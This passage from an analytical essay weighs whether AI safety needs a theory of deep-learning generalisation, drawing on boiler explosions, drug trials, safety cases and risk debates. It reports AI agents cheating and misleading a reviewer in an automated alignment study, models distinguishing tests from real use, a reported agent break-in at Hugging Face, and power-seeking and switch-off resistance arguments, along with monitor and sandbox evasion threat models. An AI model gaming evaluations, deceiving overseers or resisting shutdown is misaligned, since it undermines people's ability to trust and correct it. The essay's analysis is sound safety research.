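Mikhail Belkin, whose work made double descent famous, asks for a less demanding kind of theory. Imbue's *Can we develop theoretical explanations for today's AI systems?* (2023) quotes an essay in which he calls a mathematical theory of deep learning "a prerequisite for managing risk" as society comes to rely on AI. He doubts that people can control systems of human-like complexity, or defend themselves against hostile uses of them, without understanding the principles on which they work. The theory he has in mind would identify measurable quantities and describe their patterns mathematically, as theories in physics and engineering do, but it wouldn't need rigorous theorems. He is optimistic about finding one, because deep learning works on so many kinds of data that he expects it to depend on a few fundamental patterns.

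Simon and colleagues make a still more modest claim. They expect governments will need to regulate AI, and that a theory could identify the variables and mechanisms that regulators need in order to describe it. For example, a regulator could require developers to report a quantity that reliably tracks how much fine-tuning has changed a model. A theory of averages might be enough for this.

It wouldn't satisfy the others, because a rare but dangerous response may not show up in an average. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues need to know how a change in the data will affect behaviour outside the training distribution, and Kosoy wants a guarantee about what an agent will pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares want to know how an artificial mind will change as it becomes more intelligent. Even if learning mechanics achieved everything Simon and colleagues hope for, these critics would still think it unsafe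 to build a superhuman system.

### The steam-boiler comparison

Jesse Hoogland, one of Pepin Lehalleur's co-authors, supports the argument with a story from the Industrial Revolution in his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. By the early 1800s, engineers had greatly improved the steam engine by tinkering, and were using higher temperatures and pressures. In 1817 the boiler of a passenger steamboat exploded at Norwich. Parliament set up a select committee, which recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron in place of cast iron. According to Hoogland, the committee also called for long-term research into how steam behaves. Thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work, provided that understanding some decades later.

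Hoogland sees the same pattern in AI. Hoogland compares Britain's AI Security Institute to the committee, models that are easier to interpret to better materials, guardrails to safety valves, and tests for dangerous capabilities to pressure tests. AI still has no counterpart to thermodynamics, and Hoogland proposes singular learning theory as a starting point.

Records from the time confirm the disaster and the committee, but they suggest that theory had little to do with the remedies. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, when members discussed the explosion in May 1817, one blamed the cast-iron boiler and two others blamed the safety valve. Steam opens such a valve by lifting a weight, so adding weight lets the pressure climb further. By July, according to Hansard, the committee had found fault with both the boiler and the valve, attributing the eleven deaths (Hoogland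 says ten) to bad construction and to a person who kept adding weight to the valve.

Some people had recognised the danger before the explosion. Partington's *An historical and descriptive account of the steam engine* reproduces evidence from a witness who had refused to buy the Norwich boat because it had a high-pressure engine. German buyers had turned down every boat on the river for the same reason. The witness estimated that a safety valve cost about £4.

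Parliament knew the remedies but did not impose them. A bill to register steamboats and require an engineer to certify their boilers passed its second reading, but the House then postponed it for three months, a customary way of dropping a bill.

### What made boilers safer?

Edward Bindon Marten, in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872), includes a paper from 1866 that shows what engineers had learned by then. Marten was the chief engineer of a company that inspected and insured boilers. He had collected every record he could find of explosions since the start of the century, 1,046 in all, which had killed 4,076 people. He warned that many of the reported causes were probably wrong:

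| Reported cause | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Worn-out or corroded boilers | 145 |
| Excess pressure, from wedged or overweighted valves or other carelessness | 137 |
| Faulty construction or neglected repairs | 125 |
| Collapse of internal tubes, usually because they were too weak | 119 |
| Overheated plates, from low water, deposits or bad installation | 114 |
| Outside causes, such as lightning or fire | 9 |
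| Unknown | 397 |

Better construction, regular inspection or more careful operation could prevent every known cause, apart from the outside causes of nine accidents. Thermodynamics was more than a decade old by 1866, but Marten's main remedy was inspection. The 1817 committee's recommendations in his partial list are also all practical, including two safety valves on every boiler, each set to open at a third of the pressure the boiler had withstood in a test.

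Understanding heat did help correct false explanations. High-pressure explosions were so violent that some people thought steam must break down into explosive gases inside the boiler, and a jury in Leicester still accepted this in 1866. Marten gave the better explanation that water under pressure can be much hotter than its normal boiling point, so when the shell tears and the pressure drops, much of the water suddenly turns to steam.

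The theory that mattered most for the strength of boilers was ordinary mechanics. In a long cylinder with thin walls, the stress that tends to split the shell along its length is

stress = pressure × radius / wall thickness

When the pressure inside a boiler is 50 pounds per square inch, and the boiler has a radius of 30 inches and walls half an inch thick, the stress in the walls is 3,000 pounds per square inch. Halving the radius halves the stress. Marten describes engineers making boilers narrower to strengthen them.

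Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say that safety came to require a deeper understanding of thermodynamics as engineers pushed steam engines to extremes. Marten's records offer little support for this and fit Belkin's more modest idea of a theory much better. Engineers knew to measure pressure, and they knew that a sound boiler that holds at three times its working pressure will also hold at its working pressure. Nobody has found a comparable quantity for language models, so passing a hard test doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a situation that looks easier.

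Practical remedies had limits too. The inventor Walter Hancock patented a boiler in 1827 that would split instead of exploding, and in 1831 he carried passengers between Stratford and London on a steam-powered bus. An explosion eventually destroyed the bus, according to Princeton University's *The Inconvenience of a Blow Up* (2012).

The history of American steamboats gives some support to the point about regulation. After the steamboat Aetna exploded in New York Harbor in 1824, the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure steamboat engines. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* reports that the proposal failed because the session was nearly over and almost no information about boilers was available. By 1838, exploding steamboat engines had killed over 2,000 Americans, according to *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*. That year the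 Senate considered a steamboat bill with the help of a federally funded investigation by the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia. Legislators needed a better description of the technology, but an investigation of boilers could provide one without a new theory of heat.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a better example, nuclear power, which they say could not operate safely without nuclear physics and thermodynamics. Physicists could calculate the conditions for a self-sustaining chain reaction before they built the first reactor, and they had good reason not to look for those conditions by trial and error.

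### When failure ends the experiment

More than a thousand boiler explosions killed an average of about four people each, but others survived to examine the wreckage and build better boilers. Kosoy expects trial and error to solve the present problems with language models in much the same way, at least well enough for commercial use. But she points out that trial and error cannot work for a disaster that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to try again.

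The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that nobody can safely rehearse the worst situations. If developers could rehearse them, they could keep testing and retraining until they had covered the situations that mattered, and wouldn't need to predict which network their training would produce. Simulations can help, but a system that can take over only a simulated power grid is in a different situation from one that can take over a real grid, and giving it real control would make the test as dangerous as the event.

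Critics doubt that a failure would be so final. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* calls this claim the weakest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case, and argues that they greatly underestimate how easily people could keep control. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book relies on vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies instead of evidence. Kosoy answers such complaints by arguing that close precedents for a catastrophe will appear only when it is almost too late, so people have to reason from principles.

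That answer is fair, but it also counts against confident pessimism. Kosoy says the lack of a theory is part of the reason nobody has a watertight argument in either direction. If nobody can predict how a powerful system will behave, nobody can be confident that it is safe, but that doesn't mean it will probably be deadly. To show that disaster is the default outcome, Yudkowsky and Soares need further arguments, such as ones about which goals training is likely to produce.

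The conclusion that only a theory can provide confidence also needs defending. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on stress-testing alignment, wrote in September 2026 that checking whether models are aligned "is starting to get really hard" and requires new techniques. His example, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), was interpretability. If researchers could read a particular network's aims from its internals, they might predict its behaviour in situations too dangerous to test, even if nobody could explain why training had produced that network.

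## The view that engineering practice can make systems safe without a theory

Developers build neural networks without waiting for a theory of why the networks generalise. Some developers think they can make systems safe the same way they made them capable, by building, measuring and correcting. They would like a theory, but they think careful tests can provide enough evidence about a system's behaviour even if nobody can explain the results.

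### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher, accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper he wrote with Ben Recht. According to Synced (2017), he told the audience that "machine learning has become alchemy". *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post about the dispute, explains that he meant the field increasingly relied on tricks that work well but people understand very poorly.

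Yann LeCun of Facebook, a pioneer of deep learning, called the charge insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that engineering has almost always come before theory. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. He thought this was natural, because theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complicated ones only once they have practical importance.

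LeCun also argued that insisting on theory had already done damage. He said researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge. They turned to methods with proofs, and he compared this to looking for car keys under a street light after losing them somewhere else.

Rahimi had asked for less than LeCun supposed. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he wrote that he didn't think the problem was "one of theory". He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would show newcomers what each part of a method does. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) explained on behalf of both men that by rigour they mostly meant better experiments, controlled like those in physics. They objected to researchers who try things until a benchmark score goes up.

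In one of their examples, a change in how some software rounded numbers ruined a training run. A colleague found that the software had rounded a setting of the Adam training method from 0.999 to 1, which caused a division by zero. Finding this fault took ordinary investigation, not a theory of deep learning. Another example is less reassuring, because it shows that changing only the order in which a computer adds up numbers can lead gradient descent to a very different solution.

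Neither side wanted engineers to stop building until they had a theory. LeCun's examples show only that inventions can be useful before anyone understands them. Early aeroplanes flew but often crashed, and steam boilers kept exploding for decades.

Cryptography is harder to reconcile with LeCun's view. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* compares cryptography to alchemy in the time before Claude Shannon and others gave it a mathematical foundation. Codemakers often trusted ciphers that opponents later broke by looking for weaknesses the codemakers had missed. Developers of language models face a similar problem with users who try to make a model misbehave.

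### The record of proofs and benchmarks

Some safety researchers argue from the history of machine learning that theory is unlikely to make systems safe. In the 1980s, many researchers treated computer vision as applied mathematics and worked on geometry and optimisation. Programs became good at recognising objects much later, when researchers trained them on large collections of examples and compared them on shared tests. These safety researchers think proofs contributed little to making networks capable, so they doubt that proofs will make them safe. They agree that a usable theory would give stronger assurance than testing does, but they don't expect anyone to produce one.

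Morgan Rogers, who debated this argument online, replied that theory already guides some design choices, including ways to make training calculations more efficient. Rogers did not rule out that trial-and-error engineering could ensure safety. But plenty of people already do it, and Rogers thought safety would benefit if some of their experience went into theoretical work.

The historical argument is a good reason to expect that the next capable model will come from experiments. It is weaker for safety, because researchers competing for a higher score had no reason to accept a lower-scoring system that they could analyse, whereas a developer worried about safety might.

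In his book on machine learning benchmarks, Moritz Hardt treats shared tests as the foundation of the field. Researchers may do whatever they like with the training data, without justifying their methods in advance, as long as they compare their models on the same test set. Hardt points out that the ranking of models tends to be more reliable than their scores. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set from new photographs, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed.

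An engineer choosing between two methods needs only a reliable ranking, but a decision about safety usually depends on the actual failure rate. Suppose one model fails in one test in 1,000 and another in one in 10,000. If both fail fifty times as often in real use, the second is still the better choice, but it fails once in 200 cases, which may be far too often.

### What a drug trial shows

Doctors routinely prescribe drugs that nobody can fully explain. Metformin, a common treatment for type 2 diabetes, went on sale in the United States in 1995, and researchers still disagree about how it lowers blood sugar. Ralph DeFronzo and Anita Goodman published a major trial of the drug that year in the New England Journal of Medicine. In one part, 289 moderately obese patients whose diet had not controlled their diabetes took metformin or a placebo for 29 weeks. At the end, a standard measure of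 average blood sugar was 7.1% in the metformin group and 8.6% in the placebo group.

Because chance decided who took metformin in the trial, the two groups otherwise differed only by luck, which would almost never produce such a large difference in blood sugar. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the drug lowered blood sugar in patients like these, whatever the mechanism. A held-out test of a neural network provides equally strong evidence.

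The trial did not show what metformin does over ten years, or whether it is safe for patients with failing kidneys. Fewer than 150 people took the drug, too few to measure a very rare side effect. It is also unsafe to assume that results for one drug will hold for a similar one. Phenformin, a close chemical relative of metformin, also lowers blood sugar, but the US government took it off the market in 1977 because it could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid, which metformin causes far less often.

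Regulators allow for these gaps by requiring trials in stages, limiting who may take a new drug, and collecting reports of harm after approval. AI developers can similarly test a model, release it to a few users, watch what happens, and withdraw it if necessary.

### Repairing failures that have a benchmark

Engineers can also use tests to find a remedy. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, they had five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for a way to retrain a small open model so that it misbehaved less.

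An agent read earlier research, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their results and kept trying for up to 48 hours. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

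The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, its ordinary average is 63% but its geometric mean is 43%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing only the easiest test.

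The agents never saw the test questions. A monitor, also running on Claude, read their code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the type of misbehaviour. More importantly, the leading method for each of the ten types also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had not known about. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through difficult conversations. When agents worked with only one benchmark, however, their improvements did not generalise. The experiment therefore produced a practical rule about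 generalisation, to use several different benchmarks, without needing a theory.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas and gave each up to eight hours. The researchers covered seven of the ten types of misbehaviour, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably contributed to it.

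In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap. The released version of Opus, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But Sonnet had been optimising for results on Petri, which was also used for the final score, so this result is weaker evidence than the gains on benchmarks the agents had never seen.

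The study is good evidence that developers can reduce a failure they know how to measure. The version on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's qualifier "well-characterized" matters. If a failure is new, or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it, the agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains would survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that real models go through.

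A review of 1,601 methods found that the agents had cheated in 39, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a method that broke the rules. None of the confirmed cases affected the reported results. The reviewer found the cheating partly by reading the agents' written reasoning, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could manipulate the evaluation itself.

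### What a safety case contains

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system carries an acceptable level of risk in a particular setting. The argument is needed to connect the evidence to that conclusion, because test results alone don't show that a system is safe enough to use. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues for extending them to the most advanced AI models.

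The main claim in a safety case might be that a model will not attack outside computers during its training. Two narrower claims could support it: that the model cannot reach the internet, and that staff would stop it in time if it did. The evidence for the first could be a record of failed attempts to break out. A reviewer can then question the record or ask whether it supports the claim.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning of a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

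The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the proposed safeguards. Most of them combine something developers can measure with an assumption about cases they haven't tested:

| Safeguard | What developers can measure | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Remove training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise attempts to exploit a test | How often reviewers find cheating during training | A model that stops cheating on these tasks will also be honest on others |
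| Track whether the model recognises tests, and stop above a set limit | How often it shows signs of recognising one | It behaves the same way when it shows no signs |
| Use models from the training run to attack their own sandbox, the closed environment that contains them | Whether those models get out | Later, more capable versions will not find a way out |
| Monitor the model's actions as they happen | How many known kinds of misbehaviour the monitor catches | New kinds will look enough like the known ones |
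| Store records so that nobody can alter them | Whether the storage resists changes | Little about generalisation |

OpenAI also wants developers to keep the programs that score a model from seeing its written reasoning. Otherwise training could reward reasoning that looks innocent, and the monitor would lose a useful source of evidence.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news article, OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each safety case and any one of them to be able to veto the training run. It also wants the run to pause automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alarm in time. Developers can rehearse responding to alarms without knowing how neural networks generalise, but this only helps if the monitor raises the alarm.

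A developer can also combine safeguards so that one catches what another misses. If three safeguards each fail against one dangerous attempt in 100, and the failures are independent, all three fail together only once in a million attempts. But a model skilled enough to escape its sandbox might also be good at avoiding a monitor. If the same attempts defeat all three safeguards, the failure rate is still one in 100. A developer who measures each safeguard separately cannot distinguish these two cases.

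In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer thezvi wasn't sure that OpenAI's plan would be enough, but thought it would be a huge improvement on current practice if fully carried out. Tests can change decisions, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results.

### When a trial is a poor guide

The main objection to this view is that drug trials work under conditions AI developers may not have. The patients in a trial resemble later patients, a bad reaction harms only some people, so others can learn from it, and the drug stays the same after approval.

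A developer can make test cases resemble ordinary use by drawing them from real requests, and can gather more evidence by releasing the system gradually. Such evidence is much harder to get for situations that are too dangerous to rehearse. A model may also be able to distinguish a test from real use and behave differently, whereas a patient's blood sugar does not depend on whether the patient is in a clinical trial.

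Engineers can answer the worry about irreversible failures by keeping a model contained while they learn how it behaves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes this approach. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and on other controls. Containment gives engineers time to gather evidence, but the assumption that good behaviour will generalise matters most after release, when a failure could also do the most damage.

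The need for a stable product is perhaps the hardest to meet. Every batch of metformin contains the same molecule, but AI developers keep retraining their models and replacing them with more capable ones. They can repeat the tests, as a drug company would for a new drug, provided they know when a model has changed enough to need retesting.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news article, reports that OpenAI's leaders want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed a set level of capability. They propose to base the levels on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and equals e to the power of the average loss. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally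 likely continuations.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. It is also an average, so it can miss rare but dangerous behaviour. Perplexity could help regulators decide when a company has to rerun its tests, but the company couldn't use it to identify which situations to add to them.

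## The view that the main danger lies elsewhere

People who call for a theory and people who rely on testing both want to predict how an AI system will behave. Others worry more about systems that do exactly what their owners expect. They don't deny that a theory is missing, but they think the greatest dangers come from how people and institutions use AI, or from the goals they give it.

To see how far this is right, suppose that a complete theory of generalisation arrived tomorrow. Given a network's design, its training and a description of any situation, the theory would predict what the network will do there. This is far more than Simon and colleagues expect from learning mechanics, which would mostly predict averages. Even so, many risks would remain:

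| Risk | Would it remain? | What the theory would change |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Mostly | Models could refuse plainly dangerous requests more reliably |
| Concentration of power | Yes | Owners could rely on AI with less help from other people |
| Competition between developers | Mostly | Competitors could agree on how large the danger is |
| Badly chosen objectives | Partly | Developers could check an objective's consequences before building |
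| Accidents in use | Partly | Developers could foresee failures in conditions they had described correctly |
| Unforeseen behaviour | Much less | Developers could predict it, if they asked about the right situation |

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, lists eight risks. Four are malicious uses (crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological or chemical weapons), two are systemic (effects on jobs and on human autonomy), and two are malfunctions (unreliable performance and loss of control). Only the malfunctions come directly from not knowing how a system will behave.

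Counting two risks out of eight is a poor way to measure how much the theory matters, because the risks aren't equally bad. A permanent loss of control could outweigh the other seven.

### Misuse and accidents

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that the risks of AI come mainly from how people deploy it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but say that capable systems can cause a catastrophe only if they also gain power. They think people can prevent that with ordinary controls, which don't require a theory of why networks generalise. For example, companies can give a system access only to what it needs for its task, and install circuit breakers that halt it when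 it passes a safety limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example of misuse is an attacker who wants to trick an employee into giving away a password. The attacker asks a model to search public profiles and then write a persuasive email. Neither task is harmful in itself, and the model can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Even a theory that perfectly predicted that the model would write the email wouldn't stop the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be outside the model, such as email filters and browser protections. Against biological weapons, they would screen purchases of the materials.

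They also think that training models to refuse harmful requests is inherently brittle. That seems too strong for requests that are dangerous in almost any context, such as complete instructions for making a deadly virus. If a model refuses such a request in familiar wording but not in unfamiliar wording, its training has failed to generalise, and a complete theory could help fix that. The theory would help less with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. Attackers could use it to find the easiest way to remove the refusals.

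Misuse can also spread faster than most applications of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. How much harm they do depends on whether a new capability helps them more than it helps defenders. Programs that find security flaws automatically have outperformed people for years, and defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did when running these programs. Schools and hospitals often lack the means to do this. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones, so restricting access gives such places little time to prepare.

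The writer Derek Thompson, to whom they were responding, argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because its risks can emerge without even its developers knowing. A complete theory would be most useful against misuse when developers would otherwise be unaware of a risk. If a developer could predict a model's hacking abilities before training it, hospitals would have more time to fix security flaws in their systems.

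Accidents depend on where a model is used as well as on the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from Epic, a medical software company, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. A theory of generalisation could have predicted that the tool would do badly without this input, but only if someone had noticed that the input would be missing when the tool was needed. A careful check of the input data might have revealed the mistake without any theory.

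RAND (2026), a policy research organisation, warns that damaging incidents may become a persistent feature of a world full of AI agents. It includes contagion among the harms, so people would have to predict how the systems affect one another as well as how each behaves separately.

### Harm without a malfunction

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that doesn't require any AI system to malfunction or seize power. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Besides voting and choosing what to buy, citizens have influence because others need their work. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' labour needs those citizens to be productive and cooperative.

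In the United States, labour has received around 60% of national income for over a century. If AI systems could do nearly all work better and more cheaply, companies that kept employing people would lose business to those that didn't. Suppose the economy grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 12%. Total pay would double, but workers would have much less influence over what the economy produced. If labour's share fell to 3% instead, total pay would halve, and workers would have to compete with far richer AI businesses for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

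Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and giving the money to citizens would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would rely for their income on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion in favour of replacing more people with AI.

Kulveit and colleagues stress that all this can happen while each AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". A theory could therefore correctly predict how every system behaves without predicting the harm, which comes from the combined choices of companies, governments and customers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and not caused by any single agent. Much of the remedy it proposes concerns how society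 integrates AI and provides for people's needs.

The argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into specifying tasks and supervising AI, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to operating machines. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would push companies to give up close supervision, because people are too slow to oversee AI labour at scale. Past automation supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but it is weak evidence about AI that could also do the supervising, because earlier machines replaced people at particular tasks while people remained better at others.

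A theory of generalisation might even bring gradual disempowerment closer. Narayanan and Kapoor found that organisations making important decisions about people, such as those in criminal justice and insurance, mostly use simple statistical methods that are decades old. They think safety is a major reason, because testers can't anticipate all the conditions in which a complex model will be used. If a theory solved that problem, organisations would have one less reason to keep people in charge.

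The same applies to concentration of power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even history's most brutal regimes relied on people, who therefore had some influence over them. A ruler who could be certain that AI systems would obey every order would need fewer of the soldiers and officials who might refuse.

### Objectives that reward seeking power

Another argument is that the danger lies in the goals of AI systems. Omohundro argues in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced systems "of any design" will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteract this. The argument would also apply to a system that engineers had written line by line and fully understood.

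The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this view in two steps in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent system need not have good aims. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims help with so many different final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

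Staying switched on is one such aim. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of achieving its goal if it keeps running and a 20% chance if someone switches it off. If the agent always chooses the action with the best chance of success, it will try to stay on. The same holds for any goal the agent is more likely to achieve if it keeps running.

More resources can also be useful to an agent with a limited goal. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still use more resources to check for mistakes. If the chance of an undetected mistake is 1%, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining chance, the first check lowers it to 0.1% and the second to 0.01%. Further checks soon achieve almost nothing, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it cares about nothing else, it has no reason to stop.

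Bostrom adds several qualifications, including that an agent might not find it worthwhile to gather resources if it lacks efficient technology for doing so, or if rivals of similar power have already taken them. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom also needs to explain what it means to "promote" a goal. In the paperclip example, the thousandth check promotes the goal if any increase in the probability of success counts, however small. On a stricter definition it might not, in which case the agent would have no reason to make the check.

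The argument assumes an agent that has a stable goal and chooses its actions by how well they serve that goal. If engineers wrote the goal, a theory of generalisation would be irrelevant, and the danger would lie in a badly chosen goal. For a trained network, we must first know whether training produces such an agent, and what goal it would have. Those are questions about generalisation, so the argument doesn't remove the need for a theory of generalisation in deep learning.

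Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a system that takes instructions dangerously literally would ever get much power. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They expect organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show its true probability to be zero.

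This reply itself depends on generalisation, because it assumes that a system which behaves well in minor roles will also behave well in major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor treat pretended alignment as an engineering problem, and think developers can detect it partly by examining a system's internals. They may be right, but their confidence relies on knowledge that a theory would help to provide. Harm can also occur before deployment. The evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

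### Does theory speed up capability?

A theory could also increase the danger by helping developers build powerful systems sooner. The tools produced so far by research on training give this argument some support. Scaling laws, though empirical, help developers plan large training runs, and μP lets them set the learning rate without searching for it at full size.

For example, suppose a full training run costs $50 million and a run on a small version costs $100,000. Trying 20 learning rates on the small version costs $2 million and saves the developer one or two failed full runs, which would cost $50 million to $100 million. Neither tool has had a comparable use in safety, because neither a better learning rate nor a forecast of a model's average loss makes the model more honest.

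More recent work is harder to classify. Litman and Guo's training rule sped up generalisation, a gain in capability, but also helped a model learn human preferences from unreliable data, which could be useful for alignment. Both results come from models far smaller than the leading ones.

The argument is weaker because developers can make models more capable without the theory, by trying a change and seeing whether the loss falls. Theory only saves them time and money. Safety researchers can't use trial and error for situations that are too dangerous to rehearse, so a theory of those situations would give them knowledge they couldn't get otherwise.

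No theory yet explains why deep learning generalises, and theorists may well produce more tools for cheaper training before they find one. Research on how networks behave after a distribution shift more plausibly helps safety than research on predicting the loss, but it too could help developers train more capable models on less data.

### What a theory could do about the other risks

Defenders of theory can reply that several of the other dangers persist because nobody can prove what an AI system will do. If people could predict a system's behaviour, they could check its objective before building it. Regulators could then enforce stricter rules, and competitors would have a shared account of the danger.

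The reply is strongest for objectives. Bostrom notes that if designers can reliably give a system a stable goal, they can at least predict that it will pursue that goal. A complete theory would let developers make this kind of prediction about trained networks. They could ask what a proposed system would do if it controlled a power grid, and abandon the design if it would resist being switched off. They would still have to think of the right question and recognise a bad answer, which could be hard if the system's plan were as clever and unfamiliar as Bostrom expects a superintelligent agent's plans to be.

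Enforceable rules would also help. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, companies cut corners on safety when others suffer the consequences, and regulation can stop this by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Their examples include steamboats, mining and aviation. They also think safety helped decide which self-driving car companies succeeded, since Cruise fell behind Waymo partly because it lost its licence. Regulation has worked less well for social media, where it is much harder to show that a product caused a particular harm.

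With a complete theory, investigators could often trace a harmful output to a developer's choices, which would make it easier to hold the company liable. The theory would also weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for concentrating on downstream defences. They think it is too difficult to establish the risks of AI before deployment, and they reject numerical estimates of the risk of catastrophe because nobody has a record of similar events or a precise model like those for poker. A complete theory would supply only the part of such a model that covers the AI system. For example, it could predict which videos an algorithm will show a teenager, but not how a year of watching them will affect her.

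Governments also have to act on what they know. In 1817, Parliament knew how to make steamboat boilers safer but let the bill lapse. In their follow-up, Kapoor and Narayanan complain that the US government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency and auditing.

A shared account of the danger would stop some races between developers but not others. Suppose two developers each choose between working carefully and hurrying. If both make the same choice, each gains 5. If only one hurries, it gains 10 and the other gains nothing. Each developer that hurries also raises the probability of a disaster in which each would lose 100.

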